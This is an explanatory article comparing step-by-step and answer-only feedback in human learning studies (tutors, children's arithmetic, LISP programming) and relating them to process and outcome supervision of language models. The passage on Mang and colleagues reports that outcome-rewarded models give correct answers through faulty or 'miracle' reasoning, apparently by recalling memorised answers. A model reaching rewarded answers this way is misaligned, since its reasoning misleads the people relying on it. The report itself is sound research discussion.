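# Feedback on Steps and Feedback on Answers: What Research on Human Learning Suggests for Training AI

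## What step feedback and answer feedback are

Step feedback is information about whether the steps or the method used to solve a problem were right. Answer feedback is information about whether the final answer was right, and it may also include the correct answer. Psychologists and education researchers have compared these kinds of feedback in people since the 1960s.

Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same choice when they train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to work through problems in mathematics and programming. They can score either the reasoning that a model writes out or only its result. In model training, step feedback is called process supervision and answer feedback is called outcome supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reported the first full comparison of the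 two on a language task, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) followed six months later. The research on people is decades older, so developers might hope to borrow from it. Whether that works depends on what the human studies varied and measured.

In the equation 5 + 3 + 9 = 5 + __, the blank is 12 because both sides must have the same total. Many primary-school children get such problems wrong, and their textbooks rarely include them. A child might notice that 5 appears on both sides and work out that the blank must equal 3 + 9, but then slip and write 13. A teacher judging the method would be correct to tell this child "right", while one judging the answer would also be correct to say "wrong".

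Fyfe, DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2014), in *The Role of Feedback Type and Working Memory Capacity During Problem Solving*, gave seven- and eight-year-olds roughly these two kinds of feedback. Children in one group reported the number they had written and, if it was wrong, heard "Good try, but you did not get the right answer." Children in the other group explained how they had solved the problem and, if the explanation was faulty, heard "Good try, but that is not a correct way to solve the problem." Feedback on the method takes more work, because the child has to describe the method and the adult has to judge whether it is sound. An adult giving answer feedback needs only an answer key.

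### How a reward trains a language model

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and picks each piece according to probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times, and the training program then changes the model so that rewarded attempts become more likely. Unlike a teacher's comment to a child, the reward is just a number, and it determines only which way and how far the probabilities move.

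*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest form of outcome supervision, in which a correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the intermediate steps earn nothing. Process supervision gives every step its own score, with a line break or a special symbol separating the steps.

Suppose a model answers the equation above in two lines. It first writes that 5 is on both sides, so the blank equals 3 + 9. It then writes that 3 + 9 = 13. Under outcome supervision, the attempt earns 0. The usual training methods compare each attempt with others at the same problem, so if some of those succeeded, the model becomes less likely to write either line, even though the first is correct. Under process supervision, the first line scores well and the second badly, so training can discourage only the mistake. Researchers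 call the problem of tracing a result to the steps responsible for it "credit assignment".

Step scores come either from people who mark the steps by hand or from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of another model's reasoning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes a trade-off in which step feedback gives finer information but answer feedback uses cheaper data. It also points out that people learn in both ways. A teacher often guides a pupil through the steps, while someone learning a game may get little feedback beyond the result.

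Answer feedback is widely used in large part because it takes few resources to produce. By September 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) had described reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as the dominant recipe for training mathematical reasoning. The checker is simple software that extracts the answer from the model's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. It doesn't examine the reasoning, and if it fails to recognise a correct answer, training penalises the model for that answer.

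### Right answers from faulty steps

The child who wrote 13 had good steps and a bad answer. The reverse case causes more trouble. Consider a child who follows the rule "add the first two numbers and write the result in the blank". On 5 + 3 + 9 = 5 + __ the rule gives 8, which is wrong. On 9 + 7 + 6 = __ + 6 it gives 16, which is correct. A correct final answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive, and answer feedback on the second problem rewards a rule that the child ought to drop. (Work on automatic checkers, *Where the Verifier Fails* included, uses the same term for a checker that accepts a wrong answer. That is a different fault.)

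How much harm this does depends on the mix of problems. Suppose the faulty rule happens to work on a share *q* of the problems, and a learner with the sound method slips on a share *s*. Over many exercises, the rule earns a correct mark with frequency *q* and the sound method with frequency 1 − *s*. If the rule works on half the exercises and the learner with the sound method slips on one in ten, the sound method scores 90% and the rule 50%. If the rule works on 19 exercises in 20, it scores 95% against the sound method's 90%, and answer feedback will favour the rule for as long as the exercises stay the same. So answer feedback carries information about steps only when the problems are varied enough to expose bad methods.

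Step feedback can be difficult to give here because a sound method and a faulty one can look the same on paper. A child who understands the equation may notice the 6 on each side of 9 + 7 + 6 = __ + 6, ignore it, and add 9 + 7. The child with the faulty rule writes the same steps. To judge the method, a teacher has to ask why the child added those two numbers.

Language models produce false positives too. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read solutions from a small model trained on outcome rewards and sort its false positives into six types. They illustrate numerical coincidence with the old classroom example of cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which happens to be correct. The most common type, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing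 by *x* without ruling out that *x* is zero. A strict examiner would deduct marks for that, but a working engineer might not notice it, so false positives range from solutions that lack rigour to nonsense.

The most nonsensical false positives are the 21 that Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, in which a confused derivation jumps to the correct result. To see where these came from, they made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them 83% of the time for problems with miracle steps, against 63% for the other false positives. They suspect that the model had partly memorised the answers before this training began, in which case rewarding the answer strengthens the shortcut of recalling it instead of deriving it.

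Stronger models also gave false positives. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right for bad reasons. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were false positives, as were 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are for 2025 models on questions selected to be difficult, so they do not give the rate in ordinary use.

### How much, what and when

Studies of feedback often change several things at once. For example, a study might compare a computer tutor that interrupts a student at the first wrong line, explains the error and shows the correction with a worksheet that comes back the next day with a cross beside the final answer. The tutor's feedback covers a smaller unit of work, contains more information and arrives sooner. If the tutor's students learn more, nobody can tell from the comparison which of these differences was responsible.

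Step feedback can judge units of different sizes, and the size can change the verdict. In the example with 13, a teacher who judges the whole method calls it right, while a teacher who judges each line approves the first and rejects the second. Fyfe and colleagues gave a single verdict on the child's whole method, which is much coarser feedback than a process reward model gives.

Feedback can be a bare "right" or "wrong", the correct answer or step, or an explanation of the error. A bare "wrong" gives less guidance than a bare "right". A child told "right" can do the same again, but the child who wrote 13 has to work out whether to check the addition or abandon a good method. Feedback can come after each step, at the end of the problem or days later. Feedback on small units does not have to be quick, though people tend to assume it does, because a teacher can mark every line of last week's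 homework.

Ohlsson (2003), in *Feedback and Transfer in the Acquisition of Cognitive Skills*, varied the size of the unit on its own. In the first experiment, 104 students in Chicago learned to continue a complicated pattern of letters over twelve rounds of practice. The only messages were "Correct" and "Wrong". Each message covered one letter for half the students and a block of four letters for the other half. All the messages appeared together after the student had finished, so neither group got feedback sooner. Ohlsson also varied how often messages appeared, giving each letter or block either a 25% or a 75% chance of receiving one.

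Neither the size of the unit nor the amount of feedback made any difference on average, but the effect of each depended on the other. More frequent feedback went with better learning when it concerned single letters, and with worse learning when it concerned blocks. Ohlsson's tentative explanation is that "Wrong" under a block means only that at least one of four letters is wrong, and looking for the error takes attention that the student needs for finding the pattern. Students who got feedback on blocks also saw "Wrong" more often, in 72% of messages compared with 57% for single letters, because one wrong letter makes the whole block wrong. This is one experiment on an artificial task, but it is a clear example of extra feedback doing harm.

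### Feedback is not the same as guidance

Step feedback responds to something the learner has already done. A teacher can also show the steps in advance, by solving 5 + 3 + 9 = 5 + __ on the board before the children try a similar equation. This is a worked example, a problem shown with its full solution for the learner to study. It counts as guidance rather than feedback because the children haven't yet done any work to judge.

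Showing learners steps in advance is easy to confuse with giving feedback on steps they wrote themselves, and the difference matters when applying two well-known ideas from education to AI. The expertise reversal effect is the finding that guidance which helps beginners can stop helping, or even harm, learners with more prior knowledge of the kind of task. Guidance fading is the practice of withdrawing help in stages as the learner improves. Research on both mostly concerns steps shown in advance, as in worked examples, while process supervision scores steps that the model wrote itself. Evidence that advanced students do worse with worked examples therefore doesn't show that process supervision will hold back an advanced model.

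### Reading the numbers

Researchers mostly use the effect size, *d*, to compare results from different tests, such as a spelling test and an algebra test. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose children who got feedback average 13 out of 20 on a test, children who got none average 11, and the standard deviation is 4. Then *d* = (13 − 11) / 4 = 0.5. If the standard deviation were 8, the same two-point difference would give a *d* of 0.25.

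Education researchers customarily call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and *Can human-machine feedback in a smart learning environment enhance learners' learning performance?* repeats these labels. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) translate an average *d* of 0.55 into percentages. About 70% of the scores in the feedback groups were above the average of the control groups, compared with about 50% if feedback had no effect.

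It also matters when the researcher measures. A child whose tutor corrects every slip may finish a page of equations without an error and still be unable to solve similar ones alone the next week. Performance during practice shows how well someone does with help, and a later test without it shows what they learned. Ohlsson measured both, and added a transfer test in which students had to produce the same pattern from a new starting letter. The two groups that had done best with feedback did somewhat worse on the transfer test, while the other two did slightly better. Ohlsson thinks the best groups may have come to rely on the feedback. The shift was small, but earlier studies had also found that the best condition during practice is not always the best one afterwards.

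### Does feedback help at all?

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists took it as settled that feedback improves learning. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from 1913, held that reward strengthens a correct response and punishment weakens an incorrect one, which is similar to how reinforcement learning trains a model. An influential review by Robert Ammons in 1956 concluded that feedback improves both learning and motivation. Much later, Kluger and DeNisi pointed out in *Feedback Interventions* that Ammons had passed over some results that didn't fit this conclusion. One came from a mechanical device that gave students pure answer feedback by showing them at once whether their multiple-choice answers were correct. The device helped students in most subjects but made them worse at learning Russian vocabulary.

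Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled 607 effect sizes from earlier studies, based on 23,663 observations, in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996). On average, feedback improved performance with a *d* of 0.41, which would be worth a little more than one and a half questions on the 20-question test above. But in over a third of the cases, feedback lowered performance. Chance variation between samples could not explain this, and neither could whether people were told they had succeeded or failed.

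That is a lot of harm from something nearly everyone assumed was good, so a developer or teacher cannot argue that step feedback must be better because there is more of it. The figure of 0.41 does not settle whether step feedback is better or worse than answer feedback, because it compares feedback with no feedback.

The later meta-analysis by Wisniewski and colleagues, which covers only education, found somewhat better results. Of 994 effects, 17% were negative, and the average was 0.48 after they removed extreme values. Studies with a proper control group averaged 0.42, almost exactly the 1996 figure. The content of the feedback seemed to matter a great deal. The average effect was 0.24 for simple reward or punishment, 0.46 for corrections, and 0.99 for feedback that also helped students monitor their own learning. That last figure comes from only 42 effects, and the three kinds of feedback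 mostly come from different studies with different pupils and tasks, so those differences probably explain some of the gap.

Kluger and DeNisi explain the harmful cases in terms of attention. Feedback that makes people think about themselves, as both praise and harsh criticism do, leaves less attention for the task, and in their data such feedback did less good. Feedback also worked better on simple or familiar tasks, so they concluded that the people who need feedback most probably benefit least from the usual kind.

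## Computer tutors that check each step or only the answer

Computer tutors make it easy to compare step feedback with answer feedback, because a programmer decides exactly what the software checks. An answer-based tutor lets students work on paper and checks only the result they type in. A step-based tutor has them enter their working on the screen and checks it line by line. Researchers often call answer-based systems "computer-assisted instruction" and systems that help students partway through a problem "intelligent tutoring systems".

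### The same mistake in both kinds of tutor

In *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, a talk on intelligent tutoring systems, Kurt VanLehn illustrates tutoring with a problem about a basket of apples. In the basket, 40% of the apples have worms and 25% are rotten inside, and an apple with a worm is as likely to be rotten as one without. What is the chance that an apple has a worm but no rot? The answer is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Suppose a student overlooks the "no" and calculates the chance of both a worm and rot, 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

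With an answer-based tutor, the student types 0.10 and sees that it is wrong. The multiplication was correct, so redoing it won't help, and the student may begin to doubt the rule for multiplying probabilities, which was also correct. The student can ask for hints, but the software has no record of the work on paper, so its hints can only be about the problem in general, and the last one gives the answer. With a step-based tutor, the student first has to enter an expression for the event. The software marks "worm and rot" as wrong before the student has multiplied anything, and a hint can point to the word "rot".

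VanLehn attributes the expected advantage to students making fewer inferences between one opportunity for feedback and the next. When a tutor says "wrong" after a short chain of inferences, the student has fewer places to look for the mistake than after a long one. Hints also work better on short chains, because a student who resumes reasoning after a hint may get lost again before reaching a distant checkpoint.

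In a made-up example where each inference has a 5% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a chain of 20 comes out right about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and a chain of four about 81% of the time. A student who gets feedback only after 20 inferences is therefore told "wrong" on most attempts and has 20 places to look for mistakes, while a student who gets feedback after every four is told "wrong" less than one time in five and has four places to look.

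If feedback on smaller units were always better, a tutor that discussed the reasoning inside each step would be more effective than one that only checked the step, and a human tutor, who can interrupt anywhere, would be more effective than either.

### VanLehn's 2011 review

Many researchers believed that answer-based tutors raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, intelligent tutoring systems by 1.0 and human tutors by 2.0. The figure for human tutors came from a 1984 article by Benjamin Bloom, which relied on two studies by his students. Kulik and Fletcher (2016) point out in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that the tutored students in both studies also had a special programme of mastery learning, in which students must pass a test before moving on. That programme alone accounted for 1.2 of the 2.0 standard deviations.

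VanLehn's 2011 review gathered experiments that compared human tutoring, computer tutoring and no tutoring. "No tutoring" meant instruction that covered the same content without a tutor, according to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013). VanLehn sorted the computer tutors by whether they respond to the answer, the step, or something smaller than a step. Tutors in the last group mostly hold a typed conversation with the student about the reasoning behind a step.

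VanLehn's figure for intelligent tutoring systems is based on 54 comparisons with untutored students, from 28 evaluations. The figure for answer-based tutors comes from a 1991 meta-analysis of 165 studies. In the table, a positive effect means the kind of tutoring named first did better.

| Kinds of tutoring compared | Average effect (*d*) | Number of comparisons | Share statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
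| Human tutor against no tutor | 0.79 | 10 | 80% |
| Step-based against no tutor | 0.76 | 28 | 68% |
| Substep-based against no tutor | 0.40 | 26 | 54% |
| Answer-based against no tutor | 0.31 | 165 | 40% |
| Step-based against answer-based | 0.40 | 2 | 50% |
| Substep-based against answer-based | 0.32 | 6 | 33% |
| Human tutor against answer-based | −0.04 | 1 | 0% |
| Human tutor against step-based | 0.21 | 10 | 30% |
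| Substep-based against step-based | 0.16 | 11 | 0% |
| Human tutor against substep-based | −0.12 | 5 | 0% |

The effect size for human tutors was far below 2.0, and step-based systems were almost as effective as human tutors. VanLehn concluded that tutoring improves as the unit of interaction shrinks from the whole answer to the step, but that even smaller units bring no further improvement, a pattern called the interaction plateau.

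Some of the better evidence for the plateau comes from experiments that changed only the response to a faulty step. When a student makes a conceptual error, Andes, a step-based physics tutor, shows about a paragraph of text explaining the concept. An extended version covers the same material in a dialogue, with questions such as what acceleration measures and what happens when velocity doesn't change. The dialogue did better in the first study, but the content of the two versions was not properly matched in that study. In three later studies, with 26, 21 and 12 students, the dialogue had no advantage, and in one it did slightly worse.

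In seven larger experiments, also in physics, students wrote short explanations. When a step was wrong or missing, some students discussed it with a human tutor, some discussed it with a dialogue program, and some read a text with the same content. The groups learned about equally well, except that students who had never taken physics learned more from human tutors than from the text when the material was written for students who had. A plausible explanation is that a student who knows which step is wrong can usually work out the rest, so further help adds little unless the student lacks the necessary background.

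### How strong is the case for steps over answers?

The 0.76 and 0.31 figures come from different studies, with different students, subjects and tests, so the difference of 0.45 standard deviations may not accurately measure the extra benefit of checking steps. VanLehn also had direct comparisons for the other pairs in the table, which can be used to check how reliable such subtraction is.

Subtraction predicts the results of direct comparisons poorly. It puts substep-based tutors 0.36 standard deviations below step-based ones (0.40 − 0.76), while the eleven direct comparisons put them 0.16 above. It is also off by about half a standard deviation when human tutors are compared with substep-based systems or with answer-based systems, though the direct figure for answer-based systems comes from a single comparison.

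Direct comparisons of step-based with answer-based tutors give an average effect of 0.40, which is close to 0.45, but there are only two of them and only one was statistically reliable. Adding the six comparisons of substep-based with answer-based tutors brings the total to eight, with an average of about 0.34 and three reliable results. So tutors that respond during a problem probably beat tutors that respond only to the answer, by about a third of a standard deviation. That gain is useful, but eight comparisons are weak evidence for it.

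Step feedback may not account for all of the gain, because the two kinds of tutor also differ in other ways. Step-based tutors give hints about the next step, and many make students fix an error before going on. Students with an answer-based tutor can more easily give up, or ask for the last hint and copy the answer. VanLehn summarized about 20 studies of human tutoring and found strong evidence that both hints and feedback help, but only weak evidence for more sophisticated techniques such as detailed diagnosis of each student.

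Later reviews covered more studies of intelligent tutoring, but most of that evidence doesn't bear on the choice between checking steps and checking answers. Kulik and Fletcher started with about 550 candidate reports and kept 50 evaluations, in which the median effect was 0.66. The software had to help students while they were still working on a problem, and the control group had to receive ordinary teaching. The second rule makes sense for deciding whether schools should buy the software, but it excludes studies whose control group used an answer-based tutor.

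Kulik and Fletcher found an effect of 0.73 on tests that researchers had written themselves but 0.13 on standardised tests, according to *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025). Once they held the type of test constant, no other feature of the studies made a difference. The 0.6 difference between the two kinds of test is larger than the difference between step-based and answer-based tutors in VanLehn's table. If evaluators of step-based tutors more often wrote their own tests, that could explain part of the step-based tutors' advantage.

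Other reviews disagree about how well intelligent tutoring works. Kulik and Fletcher list averages of 0.43 across 107 findings, 0.35 in colleges, and only 0.05 in school mathematics. For answer-based systems, an average of about a third of a standard deviation has held up fairly well over several decades of reviews. The gap between that average and the school mathematics figure is poor evidence that checking steps does harm, for the same reason that the subtraction favoring step checking is unreliable.

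Olney and colleagues ran a trial comparing human tutors with Guru, a program that teaches biology through conversation and is modelled on expert human tutors. Over nine weeks, 34 tenth-grade students alternated between Guru and human tutors who knew biology but had no special expertise in tutoring. Compared with classroom teaching alone, the effect was 0.71 for Guru and 0.66 for the human tutors straight after a session, and 0.36 and 0.39 on tests one or two weeks later. This fits the plateau, since the software did as well as people, but the study did not include an answer-based tutor. The students took part in 2011, long before tutors were built on large language models.

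### Changing only the size of the unit

To isolate the effect of how much work each piece of feedback covers, an experimenter has to remove the hints and forced corrections. Corrigan-Halpern and Ohlsson (2002), in *Feedback Effects in the Acquisition of a Hierarchical Skill*, did this with the kind of letter pattern used in Ohlsson's 2003 experiment on the amount of feedback. Ninety-four undergraduates practised continuing a pattern for twelve rounds. Half got feedback on single letters and half on blocks of four. Within each half, some students saw only the word "correct" under right responses, and the others saw only "wrong" under mistakes. Each message appeared 75% of the time, so that students couldn't infer anything from a missing one.

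On average, neither the size of the unit nor the choice between "correct" and "wrong" made a difference, but the combination mattered a good deal. Students who saw "wrong" under single letters did best, and those who saw "wrong" under blocks did worst. For students who saw "correct", the size of the unit hardly mattered. The same order appeared during practice, on a test without feedback, and when students had to produce the pattern from a new starting letter.

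VanLehn's argument about short chains would predict this result, at least for errors. Corrigan-Halpern and Ohlsson suggest that telling students they are correct helps less because the message often arrives too late to teach anything. A student who already has the rule learns nothing new from it, and one who guessed doesn't find out why the guess worked. Because the task was artificial and the practice was short, the result is more useful for testing the argument than for estimating the size of the benefit in a physics course.

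### The LISP tutor

John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University ran a more realistic series of experiments with a tutor for the programming language LISP. In their theory, a skill consists of many small rules that each link a goal to an action. The tutor contains such rules for writing programs, including faulty ones that reproduce common mistakes. As the student types, the tutor compares each symbol with what its rules would produce at that point.

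Albert Corbett and Anderson built four versions of a computer tutor. In the standard version, the tutor responds to an error immediately by showing a message, deleting the error and making the student try again. The flagging version only puts the error in bold type, and the student can fix it, ask for the message or carry on. The on-demand version does nothing until the student asks for a check, and then shows the first error it finds. The fourth version gives no help with steps.

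Students in this last group had answer feedback, although they are usually described as having none. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) explain in *Cognitive Tutors* that these students could ask at any time whether their whole solution was correct, much like looking up an answer at the back of a textbook. They could also run their programs to see what happened. The experiments therefore come close to the comparison that VanLehn's review mostly lacks.

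In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program with the Lisp Tutor*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) tried the four versions on a class of 55 students, 11 of whom were in the on-demand group. The students worked through two introductory lessons with 20 exercises and then took a test on paper. In a longer experiment described by Anderson and colleagues, students went through five lessons, from the basics to recursion (functions that call themselves). They took one test on paper and one on a computer, and the table gives the average of the two.

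| Version | Two lessons: test score | Two lessons: minutes per exercise | Five lessons: test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate correction | 55% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Flagged errors | 75% | 3.9 | 55% |
| Help on demand | 75% | 4.5 | 58% |
| Answer check only | 70% | 4.5 | 43% |

None of the differences in the two-lesson experiment was statistically significant. The 55% for immediate correction may partly reflect differences in ability, because dropouts and absences had left the groups unequal, and the gaps narrowed when Corbett and Anderson adjusted for this. The groups were also small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

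Over five lessons, the three groups with step feedback scored about the same, and the group with only an answer check did reliably worse. That group also took about three times as long on the exercises as the group with immediate correction. In 2001, Corbett and Anderson reported a similar pattern for a successor, the ACT Programming Tutor. Students with immediate correction finished fastest, but the three groups with step-by-step support did equally well on the tests.

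Answer feedback was good enough over two lessons but clearly not over five, most likely because the early exercises were easy. Most students could eventually solve them alone, and anyone who gave up after at least five attempts saw a correct solution. All four groups therefore finished with much the same working programs to learn from. In the longer experiment, the students who had only an answer check failed to solve 25% of the exercises.

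Anderson and colleagues conclude that test scores depend mainly on which exercises students have solved and understood, however they reached the solutions. On this view, students learn no less from each problem they solve with answer feedback, but they get stuck. Anderson and colleagues think the group with only an answer check could conceivably have caught up with enough extra time, but the experiment didn't test that.

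In 90% of the exercises, students in the on-demand group didn't ask for feedback until they had written a complete first attempt. The tutor then showed them where the first error was, and they learned as much as students whom the tutor had corrected at every symbol. Being told where the error was seems to have mattered more than being told immediately.

In the two-lesson experiment, students who had less help rated the exercises as easier. Their difficulty ratings on a seven-point scale fell from 4.1 with immediate correction to 2.8 with only an answer check. The answer-check group also gave the highest rating for how well they had learned the material, but their ratings had no reliable connection with their test scores. Students whose errors the tutor pointed out as they made them judged their own knowledge more realistically. Test scores also depended more on general ability when students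 had less help, which suggests that the lack of help hurt weaker students more.

### Correcting a step now or later

Anderson's group originally expected immediate correction to produce the best learning. In an early version of their theory, people build new rules from their memory of solving a problem, so the tutor should keep wrong turns short. By 1990, Corbett and Anderson thought instead that people learn from the finished solution. In that case, the timing of the correction shouldn't matter, as long as the student ends up with the right program and understands it.

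There is some evidence that feedback on steps works better when it is delayed. Schooler and Anderson (1990), in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, taught small groups of beginners some LISP and tested them the next day without the tutor's feedback. All of them had received feedback on particular steps during the lesson, but half got it at the moment of the error and half after completing the expression.

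In the first experiment, immediate feedback cut practice time by about 40% and made no difference to test performance. But students in the delayed-feedback group had hardly any chance to find their own mistakes. The feedback appeared automatically as soon as they filled the last gap, and the editor made corrections awkward because replacing a function also deleted everything inside it. These students corrected only 7% of their errors themselves.

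In the second experiment, 32 new students used a better editor, and those in the delayed group got feedback only when they pressed a key to show they had finished. This time, the delayed group corrected 37% of their errors unaided during practice. On the test, they averaged 22 errors and about 19 minutes, compared with 45 errors and about 29 minutes for the immediate-feedback group. A third experiment also found a general advantage for delayed feedback.

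Schooler and Anderson offer two explanations. An interruption may push the information needed to form a new rule out of the student's working memory. And students whose tutor catches every error never practise catching errors themselves, which they will have to do once the tutor is gone. The five-lesson experiment found no such harm from immediate correction, so the harm probably depends on details such as how easily students can revise their work.

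Delaying feedback on answers can also help. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, describe a fairly robust advantage for delayed feedback in multiple-choice memory tests, with delays from 15 seconds to four days. People in those studies were remembering facts and had no steps to correct, so delay may help for quite different reasons.

### Marks, corrections and explanations

Step-based and answer-based tutors often differ in how much they tell the student, as well as in what they check. Fabienne Van der Kleij and colleagues studied this in a 2015 meta-analysis, *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes*. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, they found more than 1,600 studies and kept 40 that were good enough and compared kinds of feedback directly. Most of these involved university students.

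Only marking answers as wrong and letting students try again was the worst kind of feedback. In some cases, students given this feedback went on to do worse than students given none. The researchers attribute this to students clicking on answers without thinking until one is right. Showing the correct answer worked better, at least for simple material such as multiplication facts and foreign vocabulary. For more complex learning, explanations and hints worked best. An earlier meta-analysis from 1991, cited by Pridemore and Klein (1991), had also found larger effects for feedback with substantive information than for only marking answers right or wrong.

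The benefit of explanations varied widely, which is unsurprising because very different things counted as explanations. Some programs worked through a whole mathematics problem, while others only asked whether the student could think of a similar task. In one of the most successful studies, on basic statistics, students had to aim for 90% correct and got an automatic hint after each error, such as a reminder of what "mean" and "median" are. Alfred Valdez, who ran the study, told The Hechinger Report that learners tend to dislike hints because hints make them work, so they need a reason to use them.

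An answer-based tutor that only marks answers right or wrong uses the weakest of these three forms of feedback. Part of its disadvantage compared with step-based tutors may come from that rather than from checking whole answers instead of steps. Of the three forms, this one is also the closest to the reward in outcome supervision.

The Carnegie Mellon group tested explanations separately, by comparing a LISP tutor that explained each error with one that only pointed it out. Anderson and colleagues report that, during practice, students who got explanations made mistakes on 15% of steps, compared with 22% for the other students, and fixed 65% of their mistakes at the first attempt, compared with 38%. They did no better on tests, scoring 90% on a quiz straight afterwards and 76% on the final exam, while the others scored 91% and 80%.

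A similar experiment with the group's geometry tutor gave the same result at first. Jean McKendree, who ran it, then rewrote the messages to fit each problem more closely, and in a second study the students who saw them did better on the final test as well. Anderson and colleagues think the results differed because of how much the students practised. The LISP students had enough exercises to reach a high standard with or without explanations, so explanations only got them there sooner. The geometry students did a fixed number of problems, and some of those who got no explanations still had their misunderstandings when they finished.

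## Children told whether their method or their answer was right

In *The Effects of Feedback During Exploratory Mathematics Problem Solving*, Fyfe, Rittle-Johnson and DeCaro (2012) compared step feedback with answer feedback without the hints and forced corrections of a computer tutor. They randomly assigned children to three groups, and an adult worked with one child at a time. After each problem, the adult told the child whether their method was right, whether their answer was right, or neither, depending on the group.

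The children were American second and third graders, mostly seven to nine years old. They solved 12 problems like 5 + 3 + 9 = 5 + __ and then had a short lesson on what the equal sign means. They took a test immediately afterwards and another two weeks later. The tests measured procedural knowledge, which here means solving equations correctly, and conceptual knowledge, such as what the equal sign means.

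In the first experiment, the researchers divided 87 children by pretest score into a group with little prior knowledge and a group with moderate prior knowledge. Even in the moderate group, most children had used a correct method on fewer than 40% of the pretest problems (Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson, 2015, *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*).

Children with little prior knowledge averaged 34% on the procedural questions if they got either kind of feedback and 20% if they got none. The pattern reversed among children with moderate knowledge, who averaged 49% with feedback and 66% without it. Some of the contrasts in this experiment were only marginally significant, so the reversal is more reliable than the exact size of any one gap.

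Procedural scores did not differ reliably between children told whether their method was right and children told whether their answer was right. Feedback on the method seemed to lead to lower conceptual scores, at least among children with moderate knowledge, who scored 38% after method feedback and 55% after answer feedback.

A second experiment found the same reversal in procedural scores. Feedback helped the children who knew little and held back those who knew somewhat more. These effects were still present two weeks later, and again they didn't depend on the kind of feedback.

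### Two kinds of feedback, nearly the same verdicts

A child's method and answer differed in correctness on only 3 to 4% of trials, or less than half a problem per child over 12 problems. Most children would have heard the same sequence of "right" and "wrong" in either group, so the results don't establish that children learn equally well from feedback on methods and on answers.

The reason is that these problems are almost ideal for answer feedback, because a child's answer shows whether the method was right. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson list the methods that children use on 4 + 5 + 3 = 4 + __, where the answer is 8. Some add all the numbers and get 16. Others add the left side and write 12, add the first two numbers and write 9, or copy the 5. None of these incorrect methods gives 8.

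The groups did differ in the wording they heard, and probably in what the children paid attention to. The adult also told the answer group the correct answer. A child who hears that the blank should be 8 can look for a way to get 8, while a child who hears only that a method is wrong has less information to work with. That could explain the better conceptual scores after answer feedback, even if judging answers is no better than judging methods.

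Children in the method group also heard only whether their whole method was right, so the feedback could not show them where a mistake was. Nor did it have a chance to catch a right answer reached by faulty steps.

With a different set of problems, feedback on methods could catch right answers reached by a wrong method. Suppose 9 of the 12 practice problems looked like 9 + 7 + 6 = __ + 6, where adding the first two numbers happens to work, and the other three looked like 5 + 3 + 9 = 5 + __, where it doesn't. A child who always adds the first two numbers would hear "right" nine times from an adult judging answers, and "wrong" twelve times from an adult judging methods. A test using only the second type of problem would show which children had stopped using the rule. If answer feedback had strengthened the rule, children who received that feedback might do worse than children who had practised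 with none.

Such an experiment would need a carefully chosen test. A child who just combines the first two numbers would get two of the eight equations on Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson's 2015 test right, 3 + 7 + 6 = __ + 6 and 5 − 2 + 4 = __ + 4. The researchers inferred the children's methods on this test from their written answers, and counted any answer within one of the correct number as a sign of a correct method. That is reasonable when faulty methods rarely give right answers, but it would hide the false positives that the experiment needs to find, where a child reaches the right answer by a faulty method.

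### When a correct answer can come from a poor choice of method

Koen Luwel and colleagues used a task in which children much more often get only one of the two right, the method or the answer. *Analysing Strategy Use in Terms of the Four Parameters of Strategic Competence* (Luwel and Verschaffel, 2008) gives an early account of the experiment, and Luwel, Foustana, Papadatos and Verschaffel published it separately in 2011.

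Pupils saw a 7-by-7 grid with green blocks in some of the squares and had to say how many blocks there were. One way is to count the blocks, usually in small groups, and add them up. The other is to count the empty squares and subtract from 49. With 40 blocks, subtraction means counting only nine squares. But a pupil who counts all 40 blocks still gets the right answer, so feedback on the answer gives no reason to switch methods. Counting the blocks is slow rather than faulty, so this isn't strictly a false positive.

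The best number of blocks at which to switch methods depends on the pupil. Suppose a pupil needs half a second to count each square and an extra five seconds for the subtraction. With *n* blocks, adding takes 0.5*n* seconds and subtracting takes 5 + 0.5(49 − *n*). These are equal at *n* = 29.5, so this pupil should subtract from 30 blocks upwards. A pupil who is slower at subtraction should switch at a higher number. To estimate each pupil's switching point, Luwel and colleagues made everyone use first one method and then the other on a range of grids, and timed them.

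The 120 pupils were in their first year of secondary school in Greece. The researchers picked them from a pool of 1,689 to form three equal groups with low, average and high IQ scores. In the practice session, half the pupils in each group learned after every grid how many blocks their answer was off by. The other half learned whether they had chosen the better method for that grid, based on their own earlier times.

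| Measure | Before feedback | After answer feedback | After method feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-IQ pupils who used subtraction at all | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| Average-IQ pupils who used subtraction at all | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| High-IQ pupils who used subtraction at all | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance from the pupil's best switching point | 8.6 blocks | 6.2 blocks | 2.9 blocks |

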